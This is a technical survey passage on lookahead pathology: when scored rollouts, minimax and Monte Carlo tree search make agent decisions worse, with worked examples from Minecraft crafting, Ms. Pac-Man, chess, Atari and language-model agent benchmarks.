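*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) turns the crafting screen of the video game Minecraft into a test for language-model agents. The agent moves materials into a three-by-three grid. When the materials match a recipe, the finished item appears in a separate slot, and taking it uses them up. Li and colleagues used this environment to measure the seven-point loss mentioned earlier.

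Suppose an agent has three planks, two sticks and ten steps left to make a wooden pickaxe. It needs six moves: three to lay the planks along the top row, two to put the sticks below the middle plank, and one to take out the pickaxe. Only the finished pickaxe earns a reward. With H = 3, no rollout reaches that reward, so every candidate scores zero and the agent chooses an action by its tie-breaking rule.

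Say the agent places the first plank correctly. A single plank is also the recipe for a button, so taking a button becomes one of the candidate actions. That would use up the plank and leave too few for a pickaxe. But the pickaxe is still five moves away, so taking the button scores zero, like every other candidate. If the agent breaks ties at random among five candidates, it ruins the task at this step one time in five. If it breaks ties in favor of the base action, lookahead changes nothing. Many programs take the first of the tied candidates, so the order of the list can determine whether lookahead does harm.

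Suppose a designer adds partial credit, one point per crafted item, so that the search has something to compare. Taking the button now scores one point within the horizon, while laying the next plank and continuing toward the pickaxe scores zero, so the agent takes the button every time. Because crafting involves no chance, more rollouts don't change the result.

Neither longer rollouts nor a better score would fix this alone. Longer rollouts could still favor buttons, because the agent could make three in the nine remaining steps for three points, while the pickaxe is worth only one. If the pickaxe earned ten points, rollouts to the end of the episode could favor it, but three-step rollouts would still reach only the button.

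Scores that count points instead of wins have a similar effect in video games. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) compares several versions of a search method that builds a tree of simulated moves. The paper reports that a version biased toward high scores often got the player killed. This version ranked above the standard one in a comparison of only the games that were won, but it performed significantly worse overall.

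### Steps that cannot be undone

An agent that plans again at every step can correct some of its earlier mistakes, but only reversible ones. Suppose a travel agent program has $500 to book a flight and a hotel. A direct flight costs $300, a flight with one stop costs $220, and the cheapest hotel costs $250. The score gives credit for each booking and a little extra for a direct flight. If the rollouts end before the program looks for hotels, the direct flight scores higher, so the program buys it. If the ticket is refundable, the program can change the flight once it finds the hotel prices, though this takes a few extra steps. If the ticket is not refundable, the program has only $200 left and can't book a hotel, but its rollouts won't show this until several steps later, when they reach the hotel search.

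Making the button in the crafting task is the same kind of mistake. Dagan and colleagues make some tasks impossible on purpose by removing key materials from the inventory. An agent that uses up its last spare plank likewise makes a solvable task impossible.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the agents in their question-answering experiments still reached the right answer after a first wrong step. The agents did so 5% of the time without lookahead and 22% of the time with it, so they usually failed even with lookahead.

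Lookahead can help even when some steps are irreversible, because a search that looks far enough ahead can avoid them. Wang and colleagues also tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores in which some plausible actions lead to dead ends. A standard agent completed 61.3% of 200 tasks, and the same agent with their tree-search method completed 77.8%.

### Rollouts continued by a weaker policy

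A rollout estimates how well an action turns out when a particular policy chooses the actions after it. The proof that lookahead does no harm therefore shows only that the agent does at least as well as that policy would. If the agent normally follows a better policy, for example because its designers use a smaller model for the rollouts, the proof doesn't rule out that lookahead lowers its success rate.

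Suppose an action leads to success only if the next four steps are all correct. The agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, so the action would succeed with probability 0.95^4, or about 0.81. The continuation policy used in the rollouts gets each step right with probability 0.7, so complete rollouts give the action a score of about 0.7^4, or 0.24. A simpler alternative succeeds half the time under either policy. The alternative scores higher, so the search picks it, and the agent's chance of success falls by 31 percentage points. The rollouts would rank the two actions correctly only if the continuation policy got each step right more than about 84% of the time.

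Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon results show how much the continuation policy matters. Choosing moves by rollouts with random moves was better than playing randomly, but it still lost more than three times as many points per move as the simple network did without search. A player that had this network would therefore do much worse if it chose its moves by random rollouts instead. Tesauro and Galperin don't make this comparison, but they graded both players on the same positions.

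Stopping a rollout early can be better than continuing it with a poor policy. The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes experiments by Lorentz on three board games, in which the program cut its simulated games short and scored the position reached with a formula. Even a weak formula could compare favorably with a long random continuation.

Truncation also saves time, which the program can use to choose better moves within the rollout. Tesauro and Galperin's two larger networks were at least a hundred times slower than their simple ones, so complete rollouts with them took too long for real games. But with rollouts cut off after 11 steps, even the smaller of the two lost less than half as much per move as the best simple network did with complete rollouts.

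### When two steps are enough

The worst result for short lookahead comes from the same paper as some of the clearest evidence in its favor. In question-answering experiments with four language models and two agent designs, Wang and colleagues compared an agent that took the link with the highest immediate score to one that simulated two steps and added up the scores. The table gives the average percentage of questions each answered correctly and how often each began by choosing a trap, one of the tempting wrong links described earlier.

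| Question set | Correct, no lookahead | Correct, lookahead | Trap first, no lookahead | Trap first, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8 | 66.5 | 56.3 | 24.7 |
| WebQSP | 78.2 | 84.7 | 51.8 | 18.9 |
| GrailQA | 76.5 | 81.6 | 58.7 | 27.1 |

Lookahead did better in all 24 combinations of question set, model and agent design, by 0.8 to 10.8 percentage points. More elaborate search helped further. The tree-search method, which used a language model to judge whole simulated paths instead of adding up scores for single steps, reached 71.8% on CWQ.

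The conditions suited short lookahead. The agent simulated the true graph, and the researchers ensured that each graph contained a path to the answer. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two links and CWQ questions two to four, so a two-step rollout often reached the answer or came close. The base policy was also weak, choosing a trap more than half the time. These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies when the decisive reward lies beyond the horizon. Accuracy fell as questions required more links, both with and without lookahead, but it fell more slowly with lookahead.

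### Shallow lookahead in Ms. Pac-Man

*Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World* (Matuz and Lőrincz, 2011) contains an early measurement of harm from short lookahead. Their program played the first level of Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while four ghosts chase the player. Eating one of four power dots lets the player eat the ghosts for 15 seconds. The first ghost is worth 200 points, and the value doubles with each further one, up to 1,600 for the fourth.

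The base policy was a short list of rules that an optimization program had selected for high scores. One pair of rules made Ms. Pac-Man zigzag next to a power dot while few ghosts were near. The list had no rule for waiting, but the zigzagging let the ghosts come closer, so Ms. Pac-Man could then eat several of them.

Matuz and Lőrincz added a search through a simplified model of the game. For each simulated path, the program added the points earned along the way to an estimate of what it would score afterwards.

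| Steps of lookahead | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6,680 | 6,089 | 4,702 | 4,622 | 6,013 | 6,533 | 6,601 | 7,130 |

With four steps of lookahead, the program scored 31% lower than with none. It scored lower at every depth from one to nine steps, although the difference at nine was small. Only the search to 45 steps did better than the rules alone.

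Matuz and Lőrincz attribute the losses to the value estimate at the end of the path. Eating a power dot had usually led to high rewards because the base policy first waited for the ghosts. The estimate therefore rated eating the dot highly even when no ghosts were close. A shallow search relied on this estimate and ate the dot at once, without the wait that had made doing so valuable. A deep search could simulate whether the ghosts would be within reach.

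This explanation is convincing, but the study did not test it separately, for example by replacing the estimate while keeping the depth the same. The simulator also assumed that dangerous ghosts always chase Ms. Pac-Man, although in the actual game they sometimes move at random. But the study used the same simulator at 45 steps, where lookahead helped, so this inaccuracy alone cannot explain the losses.

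The study measured points, which are not the same as success. With 45 steps of lookahead, the average score rose by only 7%, but the number of lives lost fell from 2.82 to 1.25 out of three. The benefit would have looked much larger if the agent had been judged by survival. Matuz and Lőrincz don't report lives lost for the shallow searches, so we can't tell whether those searches made Ms. Pac-Man die more often or only eat fewer ghosts.

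### How far ahead to look

A longer horizon includes more of the relevant rewards, but it also adds error. If each simulated step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the score, the standard deviation of the total noise is 0.17 after three steps and 0.55 after 30. If a learned simulator predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, 86% of three-step rollouts are correct throughout, but only 21% of 30-step rollouts are.

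Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyze this trade-off for an agent that estimates the rules of its environment from data and then finds the best policy under the estimated rules. They control the horizon through a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps. Let L be the effective horizon of the task itself, R the largest reward per step, and n the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

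R(L − h) + 2Rh² √( ln(2SAP/δ) / (2n) ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h under some set of rules. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as h approaches L. The second term is the loss from planning with estimated rules. Doubling the horizon at least quadruples the second term, and using four times as much data halves it.

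P grows with the horizon. If an agent cares only about the next reward, the same policy is best whatever the rules for moving between states, but if it looks far ahead, almost any policy may be optimal under some rules. The agent that looks far ahead therefore chooses from a larger set, and is more likely to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimates. This is the optimizer's curse applied to whole policies instead of single actions.

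The bound describes the general trend but is too conservative for choosing a specific horizon. For a task with ten states and two actions, and with δ = 0.05, it favors a ten-step horizon only once the agent has about 11,000 observations of each action in each state. In practice, planning ahead helps with far fewer. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99 and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well above zero but far below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data.

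Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with an accurate simulator, where the only source of error was the limited number of rollouts. They used RockSample, a task in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks and episodes last hundreds of steps, and tried depths of up to 20 steps with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 rollouts per decision. An intermediate depth earned the most at each of these rollout counts, and the best depth increased with the number of rollouts. The experiments only compare search depths with each other, so they don't show whether the deeper searches did worse than a base policy without search.

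*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that an intermediate setting worked best when planning with a learned model. Varying the discount factor had much the same effect as varying how often the agent acts at random. One possible reason, given in the paper, is that random actions make later states less predictable, so those states count for less in the plan. If this is right, a rollout that follows a very erratic policy may have a short effective horizon no matter how many steps it runs.

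When a rollout stops early, an estimate of the remaining return can replace the steps that weren't simulated, as in backgammon and Ms. Pac-Man. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives a bound on the resulting error, assuming an exact model and a search through every possibility. If the estimate is wrong by at most e, the value calculated after D steps of search is wrong by at most γ^D × e, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 73% of e after three steps and 12% after 20. But many agent tasks are scored only on success at the end, without discounting. γ is then 1, so the limit stays at e however many steps are searched.

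The right horizon also depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari show in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that, with an accurate model, the loss from a short horizon depends on how the rewards are distributed and how the actions move the agent between states. In the crafting task, three steps are too few when the pickaxe is five moves away, but enough once all three planks are in place.

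## Can searching deeper make decisions worse?

Searching deeper can make decisions worse, even though it is the obvious remedy when rollouts mislead because they stop too early. Chess programs have for decades played better by searching more moves ahead, but around 1980 Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found that deeper search leads to worse moves in simple mathematical models of a game. Researchers call this lookahead pathology and have since found it in some real games and in path-finding. It can also affect Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo.

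### Minimax search

A program for a two-player game usually can't follow every line of play to the end. With minimax search, it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, evaluates each position it reaches with a formula, and works backwards. A position where the program moves next gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it, and a position where the opponent moves next gets the lowest.

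Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The formula assigns values of 3 and 8 to the positions after the replies to A, and 5 and 6 to those after the replies to B. The opponent would choose the reply with the lower value, 3 after A or 5 after B, so the program plays B.

If the values are exact, minimax finds the best move. In practice they are estimates, and minimax treats them as if they were exact.

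### How errors grow from level to level

The simplest model is a game in which every position offers two moves and one of the players can always force a win. Call a position won if that player is the one to move, and lost otherwise. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the values at the bottom of the tree are independent of each other and w is the share of won positions, the share stays the same from level to level when

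1 − w = w²,

which gives w = 0.618. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, explains why this share matters. With any other share among the final positions, the same player wins nearly every long game, and there is little left to decide.

Now suppose the program misjudges each position at the bottom of its search with a small probability p. One level up, there are three cases:

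| The two moves lead to | How often | True value | Chance of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| two positions won for the opponent | 0.382 | lost | about 2p |
| one won and one lost for the opponent | 0.472 | won | about p |
| two positions lost for the opponent | 0.146 | won | close to 0 |

In the first row, one misjudged position is enough to make a lost position look won, and there are two chances for this to happen. In the second row, only an error about the winning move matters. In the third, the program would have to misjudge both positions. The average chance of a wrong value is therefore

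0.382 × 2p + 0.472 × p = 1.24p.

Backing up the values by one level has made them 24% less reliable. The error grows faster when there are more moves to choose from. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, gives growth factors of 1.62 for five moves and 2.82 for forty moves, slightly more moves than a typical chess position offers.

The error compounds with each level of backing up. In the two-move game, an error rate of 1% grows to about 7.5% after ten levels. A program choosing between a winning and a losing move is right 99% of the time if it evaluates the two resulting positions directly, but about 93% of the time if it searches ten levels further.

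Evaluating positions more finely than won or lost does not necessarily help. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) studies evaluation functions with any finite number of values. In his model, whenever the choice of move matters, m moves are right and n are wrong. He proves that for almost every evaluation function, and for all but finitely many combinations of m and n, the probability of choosing a right move approaches m/(m + n), the same as for a random choice, as the search gets deeper. This happens because deeper search makes it more likely that all the moves receive the same value, which forces the program to choose at random. The probability stops declining only when the search reaches the end of the game, where the values are exact.

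Both models assume that evaluations are equally accurate at every depth. Nau's second paper drops this assumption by using a real game, invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until a single square is left. If it contains a one, the player who moved last wins. Counting the ones on the remaining board is a sensible evaluation, and it becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. In games with up to seven moves left, deeper search tended to help. As games grew longer, up to the fifteen moves Nau could compute, it more often lowered the chance of choosing correctly.

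### Why chess programs benefit from depth

In the model, knowing that one move wins says nothing about the move next to it. In chess, most moves change only a small part of the board, so neighboring positions tend to have the same outcome. Beal added this to the model by assuming that in a fraction f of cases, all the positions reachable from a given position have the same value. With two moves per position, errors then grow at each level by a factor of

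2√(L(1 − f)),

where L is the share of lost positions, which itself depends on f. For f = 0 this is the old factor of 1.24. At f = 0.42 it is about 1, so depth neither helps nor hurts. At f = 0.7 it is 0.75, and every level of search removes a quarter of the errors. Clusters help because a position with several winning moves still looks won when the program misjudges one of them.

Beal checked the assumption on the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, for which computers have worked out every position. If the values were independent, all moves would lead to the same result in about a quarter of positions. The actual share was between 77% and 86%, depending on the pawn's file, which corresponds to f between 0.7 and 0.8. Beal points out that this is an average over all possible positions and may not describe the ones that come up in play. Competent players spend much of their time in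 positions where one move is better than the rest.

Searching deeper also helps because it brings the search closer to positions whose value is certain. In the two-move model, an evaluation would have to make about 19% fewer errors with each further level to offset the growth in error. Few evaluation formulas improve that quickly, but many games can end early, and a checkmate within the search has an exact value. Pearl suggested that such early endings prevent pathology. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* describes the supporting analysis, in which a pathological tree stops being pathological if each position ends the game with a probability above a certain threshold.

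*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), written in the 1980s, tested the idea on the board-splitting game. This game never ends early, but some positions are already decided. For example, a player who needs a one and moves last has won as soon as a whole row consists of ones. Abramson compared the plain count of ones with a version that gave decided positions the highest or lowest possible value. For each setting, a player who looked several moves ahead played 100 random boards against one who saw only the next move. The modified count eliminated the harm from deeper search in every setting where it had occurred with the plain count. Recognizing wins also helped in settings where deeper search had done no harm. In a 12-move game, a player who looked ten moves ahead won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the modified one.

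The experiment is small, and the patterns Abramson chose favored the player who moved last. But the two evaluations differed only in whether they recognized decided positions, so the comparison isolates that difference fairly well. It also suggests a simple fix, since a program may not need a better estimate for every position if it can recognize the few whose outcomes are certain.

### Three factors

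Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought these explanations together with simulated games and experiments on real ones. They found that three properties matter most:

- **Branching factor.** This is the number of moves per position. More moves give errors more chances to change the result.
- **Similarity of nearby positions.** The more independent the values of neighboring positions are, the faster errors grow.
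- **Fineness of the evaluation.** This is the number of different values the evaluation can take. A coarse one produces many ties, which the program can only break at random.

Searching deeper is most likely to make decisions worse when there are many possible moves, nearby positions have little in common, and the evaluation is coarse. Nau and colleagues also tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. In some situations in all three games, looking further ahead led to a worse choice. Good chess programs benefit from searching deeper on average, but not in every position.

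How much fineness matters depends on what the errors look like. *Pathology in Heuristic Search (2008)* uses a model in which positions have real-number values instead of being won or lost. Modeling the evaluation's errors appropriately is enough to remove the pathology in this model. Some of the pathology in the early models therefore came from treating every error as mistaking a win for a loss or a loss for a win, when a real formula is more often slightly wrong.

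### Searching without an opponent

An agent that shops on a website or looks for a route has no opponent, so it takes the best value at every level. In 2003, Vadim Bulitko and colleagues used a small artificial tree to show that pathology can arise in this case too.

Tavčar (2012), in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, tested the three factors on artificial one-player trees, with 10,000 trees for each combination. Similarity had the largest effect. Deeper search made decisions worse for most combinations of branching and fineness when neighboring positions had independent values, but this harm mostly disappeared when the values were as similar as possible. In randomly generated mazes, the harm also decreased as similarity rose.

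*Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2006), the largest study of this kind, shows how easy it is to blame depth for effects that have another cause. A simulated character walked to a goal on maps from commercial computer games. It searched all squares within d steps, walked to the most promising one at the edge of that area, and searched again. In 62% of 1,000 problems, at least one increase in d within the range 1 to 10 made the whole path longer.

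Yet only 3.9% of individual squares were pathological, meaning that one more step of lookahead turned a right move into a wrong one. Luštrek and Bulitko then counted a problem as pathological only if searching deeper raised the share of wrong moves by more than 9%. For the walking character, 58% of problems still met this condition, but only 4% did when they tested single moves from randomly chosen squares.

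Two features of the procedure explain most of the gap. A character that looked d steps ahead also walked d steps before searching again, so it searched less often when it looked deeper. When it searched before every step, the share of pathological problems fell from 58% to 13%. The character also corrected its distance estimates as it walked, which helped short searches more. The share was 20% when the measurement left out these corrections. An agent that searches before every step avoids the first effect.

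It is less clear which kind of distance estimate is safest. *Thinking Too Much* describes conflicting results. Estimates that never exceed the true distance prevented pathology on small artificial trees, but pessimistic estimates prevented it in the eight-puzzle.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax examines every line to a fixed depth. Monte Carlo tree search instead adds positions to its tree one at a time and spends more effort on promising moves. Its best-known version is UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. Each iteration has three steps:

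1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest value of Q + c√(ln n / m). Q is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that the designer sets.
2. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, it evaluates it with a formula, a neural network or random play to the end of the game.
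3. It adds the result to the average of every position it passed on the way.

At positions where the opponent moves, the program scores results from the opponent's side. When its search budget runs out, it plays the move with the highest average result.

The square root is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, 80 for a move with an average of 0.6 and 20 for a move with an average of 0.5. The bonuses are 0.24c and 0.48c. With c = 1, the program tries the second move next, even though its average is lower. With c = 0.2, it tries the first again.

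Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best move if it runs for long enough, but their proof does not guarantee that each increase in the search budget improves the decision.

### Games in which one slip loses

In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether UCT can make worse choices as it searches longer. They invented a family of games, critical win-loss games, in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. A player in a won position has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability, the critical rate. Every move from a won position keeps the win when the critical rate is 0, and exactly one does when it is 1.

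For each combination of settings, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, 50 moves deep, in which the player to move was winning. They ran UCT with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations and counted how often it found a winning move. To make the evaluation errors realistic, they sampled from the scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions without searching.

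At a critical rate of 1, UCT showed pathology for every number of moves per position, value of c and source of evaluations tested, including an Othello program. It also showed pathology in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep. At a critical rate of 0.9, the pathology was clearest with many moves per position and a large c, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. Minimax search also did worse with depth in these games, mainly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. The evaluations were fine-grained, so a fine scale alone does not prevent pathology.

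UCT had little trouble with Pearl's board-splitting game, the classic example of a game where searching deeper makes minimax's decisions worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan could test only small versions of the game because the program has to keep the whole tree in memory.

Critical rates in real chess positions can be just as high. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated them from deep Stockfish searches of about 20,000 positions in each of four samples, and 40 to 50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9. This probably overstates how often a single mistake loses the game, because they counted any positive Stockfish score as a win. In a balanced position, a small inaccuracy can turn a slightly positive score into a slightly negative one without losing the game. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not show that UCT gets worse with a larger budget in chess itself, and they leave real games for further work.

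### How perfect evaluations can mislead a search

Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that pathology can arise even when every evaluation is exactly right, because UCT averages the values of the positions below a move, while minimax takes the best or worst of them. The table shows the effect of averaging in an example with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. It gives the share of positions that are winning for the program at various distances below a good and a bad first move.

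| Further moves | After the good move | After the bad move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.668 | 0.666 | 0.002 |

Right after the first move, the evaluation separates the two options perfectly. The difference then halves with each move, because both sides make mistakes in most lines of play, and these mistakes soon matter more than the first choice. The deeper levels contain most of the positions, so they largely determine the average.

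The average hides the difference only if the search spreads its visits evenly, and the theorem ensures this by requiring a very large c. For a budget of N iterations, c must be at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), which is about 330 for N = 100. Results lie between 0 and 1, so with a constant that large they have practically no effect on where the search goes. With a smaller c, UCT soon concentrates on the better replies, and its averages move toward the true values. However, Nguyen and Ramanujan often observed pathology with much smaller constants than the theorem requires.

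Even when the search spreads its visits evenly, the good move keeps a small advantage. In the two-move example, it has one more winning position than the bad move at each complete level. After ten complete levels and half of the next, it has about ten more winning positions, out of some 1,500 positions on each side. If the search picked the positions in the half-finished level at random, chance typically shifts this difference by about 13, which is enough to make the bad move look better fairly often. The effect of chance grows faster than the good move's advantage as the tree gets larger.

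### A correction for learned values

The Atari agents described earlier did worse with search because their networks overrated unfamiliar states. Hallak and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a penalty from every action except the one the agent would have taken without search. The penalty is meant to cancel the extra inflation that comes from the noisier estimates after unusual actions:

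γ^d × [ √(ln A) × (u√d − v√(d − 1)) − (u − v)/√8 ].

Here d is the search depth, A is the number of actions, and γ is the discount factor. The error v measures how much the network's value for the agent's usual action changes after one step of search, and u is the average of this error over the other actions. The search already calculates these values, so the correction adds almost no computation.

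Given the errors and numbers of actions reported earlier, the penalty for a two-step search without discounting is about 1.1v in Breakout and 2.8v in Frostbite. This fits the finding that uncorrected search did the most damage in Frostbite.

With the correction, search beat the original agents at every depth from one to four, and scores rose with depth. At depth four, scores were often more than twice the original agents' scores, and about five times as high in the game BeamRider. Asteroids was the only game where search worked equally well without the correction.

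The evidence is a little weaker because Hallak and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a constant and tried several values for it. With a large enough constant, the agent always takes its usual action, so tuning could have prevented losses even if the formula were wrong. But tuning can't explain the doubled scores, which required the agent to depart from its usual action and be right.

Agents that used search throughout their training needed no correction, because they had learned from the states that search leads to. After two days of training, an agent searching four steps ahead scored 17,929 points in Asteroids, compared with 2,093 for an agent searching one step ahead. More depth did not always help. In Breakout, the score fell from 581 at depth two to 420 at depth three, then rose to 620 at depth four.

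### From game trees to short rollouts

An agent that scores short rollouts takes a maximum only once, when it compares the average scores of its candidate actions. Within each rollout, it follows a policy and does not pick the best or worst of several continuations, so the 24% growth per level does not apply. It would face a similar problem if it branched at every simulated step and kept the highest score each time. In Hallak and colleagues' analysis, the resulting bias grows roughly with the square root of d × ln A.

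The weakness of averaging does carry over. The table of winning positions also gives the expected scores of rollouts in which both sides move at random and a perfect evaluation scores the last position. Suppose an agent runs five such rollouts for each of the two first moves. It always picks the good move with a horizon of one step, but does so only 79% of the time with three steps and 54% with six, which is little better than chance. The shortest rollout is best here, whereas in the crafting task three steps were too few to reach the reward. The best length depends on whether the score at the cut-off is a better guide than playing on with the rollout policy. If both sides always played correctly after the first move, the agent could tell the two moves apart at any horizon.

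Most of these studies compare deep search with shallow search. A program can get worse between 100 and 10,000 iterations and still choose better than it would without search, so pathology does not imply a negative lookahead gain. The Atari experiments also test the agent without search. Their setup resembles that of language-model agents, with a strong base policy, a search only a few steps deep, and a learned model that supplied the score. The largest losses came from looking a single step ahead, so even shallow search can make an agent's decisions worse.

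## How often do scored rollouts lower success in games, question answering and planning?

The Atari experiments measured points instead of success rates. Li and colleagues measured how lookahead changed the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on six tasks. The rate rose on five and fell on one.

### Six tasks and three kinds of lookahead

On four of the tasks, the agent compared single actions by truncated rollouts:

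- **HotpotQA.** The agent answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, which it has to search for and read.
- **FEVER.** The agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information.
- **TextWorldExpress.** The agent does household tasks in a text game, such as finding an object and heating it.
- **Plancraft.** The agent crafts an item from a given set of materials, as in the pickaxe example.

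The agent tried five candidate actions, running five three-step rollouts for each. The rollouts ran in exact copies of the environment, which also supplied the scores. The model chose its actions with enough randomness that repeated rollouts could differ.

Only the first four tasks test truncated lookahead, because the other two don't cut rollouts short. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. The model proposed three complete action sequences, the program simulated each to the end, and the agent carried out the one with the highest reward. In APPS, where the agent solves programming problems, the model wrote three programs, and the agent used the first one that passed the test cases.

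| Task | Success without lookahead (%) | Success with lookahead (%) | Gain (points) | Tokens used, relative to no lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.0 | 97.0 | +48.0 | 10.63 |
| FEVER | 37.0 | 99.8 or 59.8 | +62.8 or +22.8 | 17.87 |
| TextWorldExpress | 67.5 | 99.3 | +31.8 | 2.15 |
| Plancraft | 29.8 | 22.8 | −7.0 | 6.13 |
| WebShop | 7.2 | 43.0 | +35.8 | 5.56 |
| APPS | 60.5 | 79.5 | +19.0 | 3.65 |

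On Plancraft, the agent used six times as many tokens and succeeded less often. Plancraft was the only one of the six tasks where success fell. Four of the six, including Plancraft, used truncated rollouts.

FEVER has two figures because the paper contradicts itself. An appendix table describing the tasks gives constant lookahead 99.8% success, with a matching gain of 62.8 points. Another appendix table gives 59.8%, and the text next to it repeats that number, so the discrepancy isn't limited to one table cell. The costs conflict too. The paper reports that constant lookahead averages 6.00 times the base cost, but the six costs in the table average 7.67. They would average 6.00 if FEVER's cost were 7.87 instead of 17.87. With 99.8% success at a cost of 7.87, constant lookahead would have had higher success and lower cost on FEVER than all seven of the paper's selective methods, which look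 ahead only at some steps. The published numbers don't settle which version is right, but constant lookahead raises success on FEVER in both.

Li and colleagues also tested two other small models, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, but only with the selective methods. The appendices give no results for these models with lookahead at every step. The only results without lookahead are 7.2% for Phi on FEVER and 36.5% for Llama on TextWorldExpress. The Plancraft loss has therefore been shown for only one small model.

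### When the score contains the answer

The gains in question answering depend on scores computed from the correct answer, which a deployed agent would not have. In HotpotQA, the score is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Suppose the five candidates include answering "Lyon" or "Marseille". The program submits each answer in a copy of the environment, finds that one scores 1 and the other 0, and then submits the better one in the real environment. A candidate that starts a new search can also lead to a graded answer within three steps.

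FEVER has only three possible verdicts, so five candidates can cover all of them. An agent whose candidates always included all three could score 100% without reading any evidence. On its own, the model was right 37% of the time, not much better than random guessing.

These two experiments show how often the model proposes a right answer that a perfect judge could pick out. They provide little evidence about lookahead with noisy scores, because in practice an agent has to estimate whether an answer is right.

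The WebShop agent also received the final reward of each sequence before it bought anything. Three independent attempts at the base success rate of 7.2% would have produced at least one success in about 20% of episodes. The agent reached 43%, perhaps because it could plan again after each step, or because the model plans better when it writes out a whole sequence. The APPS result is closer to normal use, since programmers often have tests to run before they submit their work.

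Excluding the two question-answering tasks leaves only two tasks with truncated rollouts, one with a large gain and one with a loss. On Plancraft, the agent also had an exact copy of the environment and the environment's own score, so neither a faulty simulator nor a mistaken judge can explain why it did worse.

### How certain is the Plancraft loss?

Li and colleagues don't state how many episodes they ran, but their success rates are consistent with three runs of 200 episodes. In the main comparison, all 21 success rates for Plancraft have 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 after the decimal point, as expected if each success in 600 episodes adds a sixth of a percentage point. The paper does mention three runs with different random seeds.

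If this inference is right, the agent succeeded in 179 of 600 episodes without lookahead and in 137 of 600 with it. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 2 to 12 points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the loss.

However, this calculation treats all 600 episodes as independent. The three runs may have used the same 200 tasks, and a model often succeeds or fails at the same task each time. In the extreme case, each policy would have only 200 independent episodes, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and the interval would run from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 2. Comparing the two policies task by task could narrow the interval, but that requires results for individual episodes.

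The seven selective methods provide some further evidence, as all of them scored between 16.3% and 23.3% on Plancraft with Qwen3-4B, compared with 29.8% without lookahead. But these comparisons share the same base figure, so if the base policy scored unusually high by chance, every method would look harmful. The implementation also matters. One selective method scored 23.3% in the main experiment and 27.2% in an appendix experiment with different code and more input features, a difference of more than half the reported loss. The loss is probably real, but seven points is only a rough estimate of its size.

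The method that scored 16.3% used about half as many tokens as lookahead at every step, which scored 22.8%. If each use of lookahead carried the same small risk, lookahead at every step should have scored lowest, so the harm did not simply increase with the amount of lookahead.

Lookahead turned about 23% of the expected successes into failures, a loss of seven points overall. The risk per step could still be very small. If the agent made ten choices in each episode and lookahead never rescued a failing episode, a 2.6% chance of ruining the task at each choice would be enough to cause this loss. With 20 choices, a 1.3% chance would be enough.

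### What might have caused the loss

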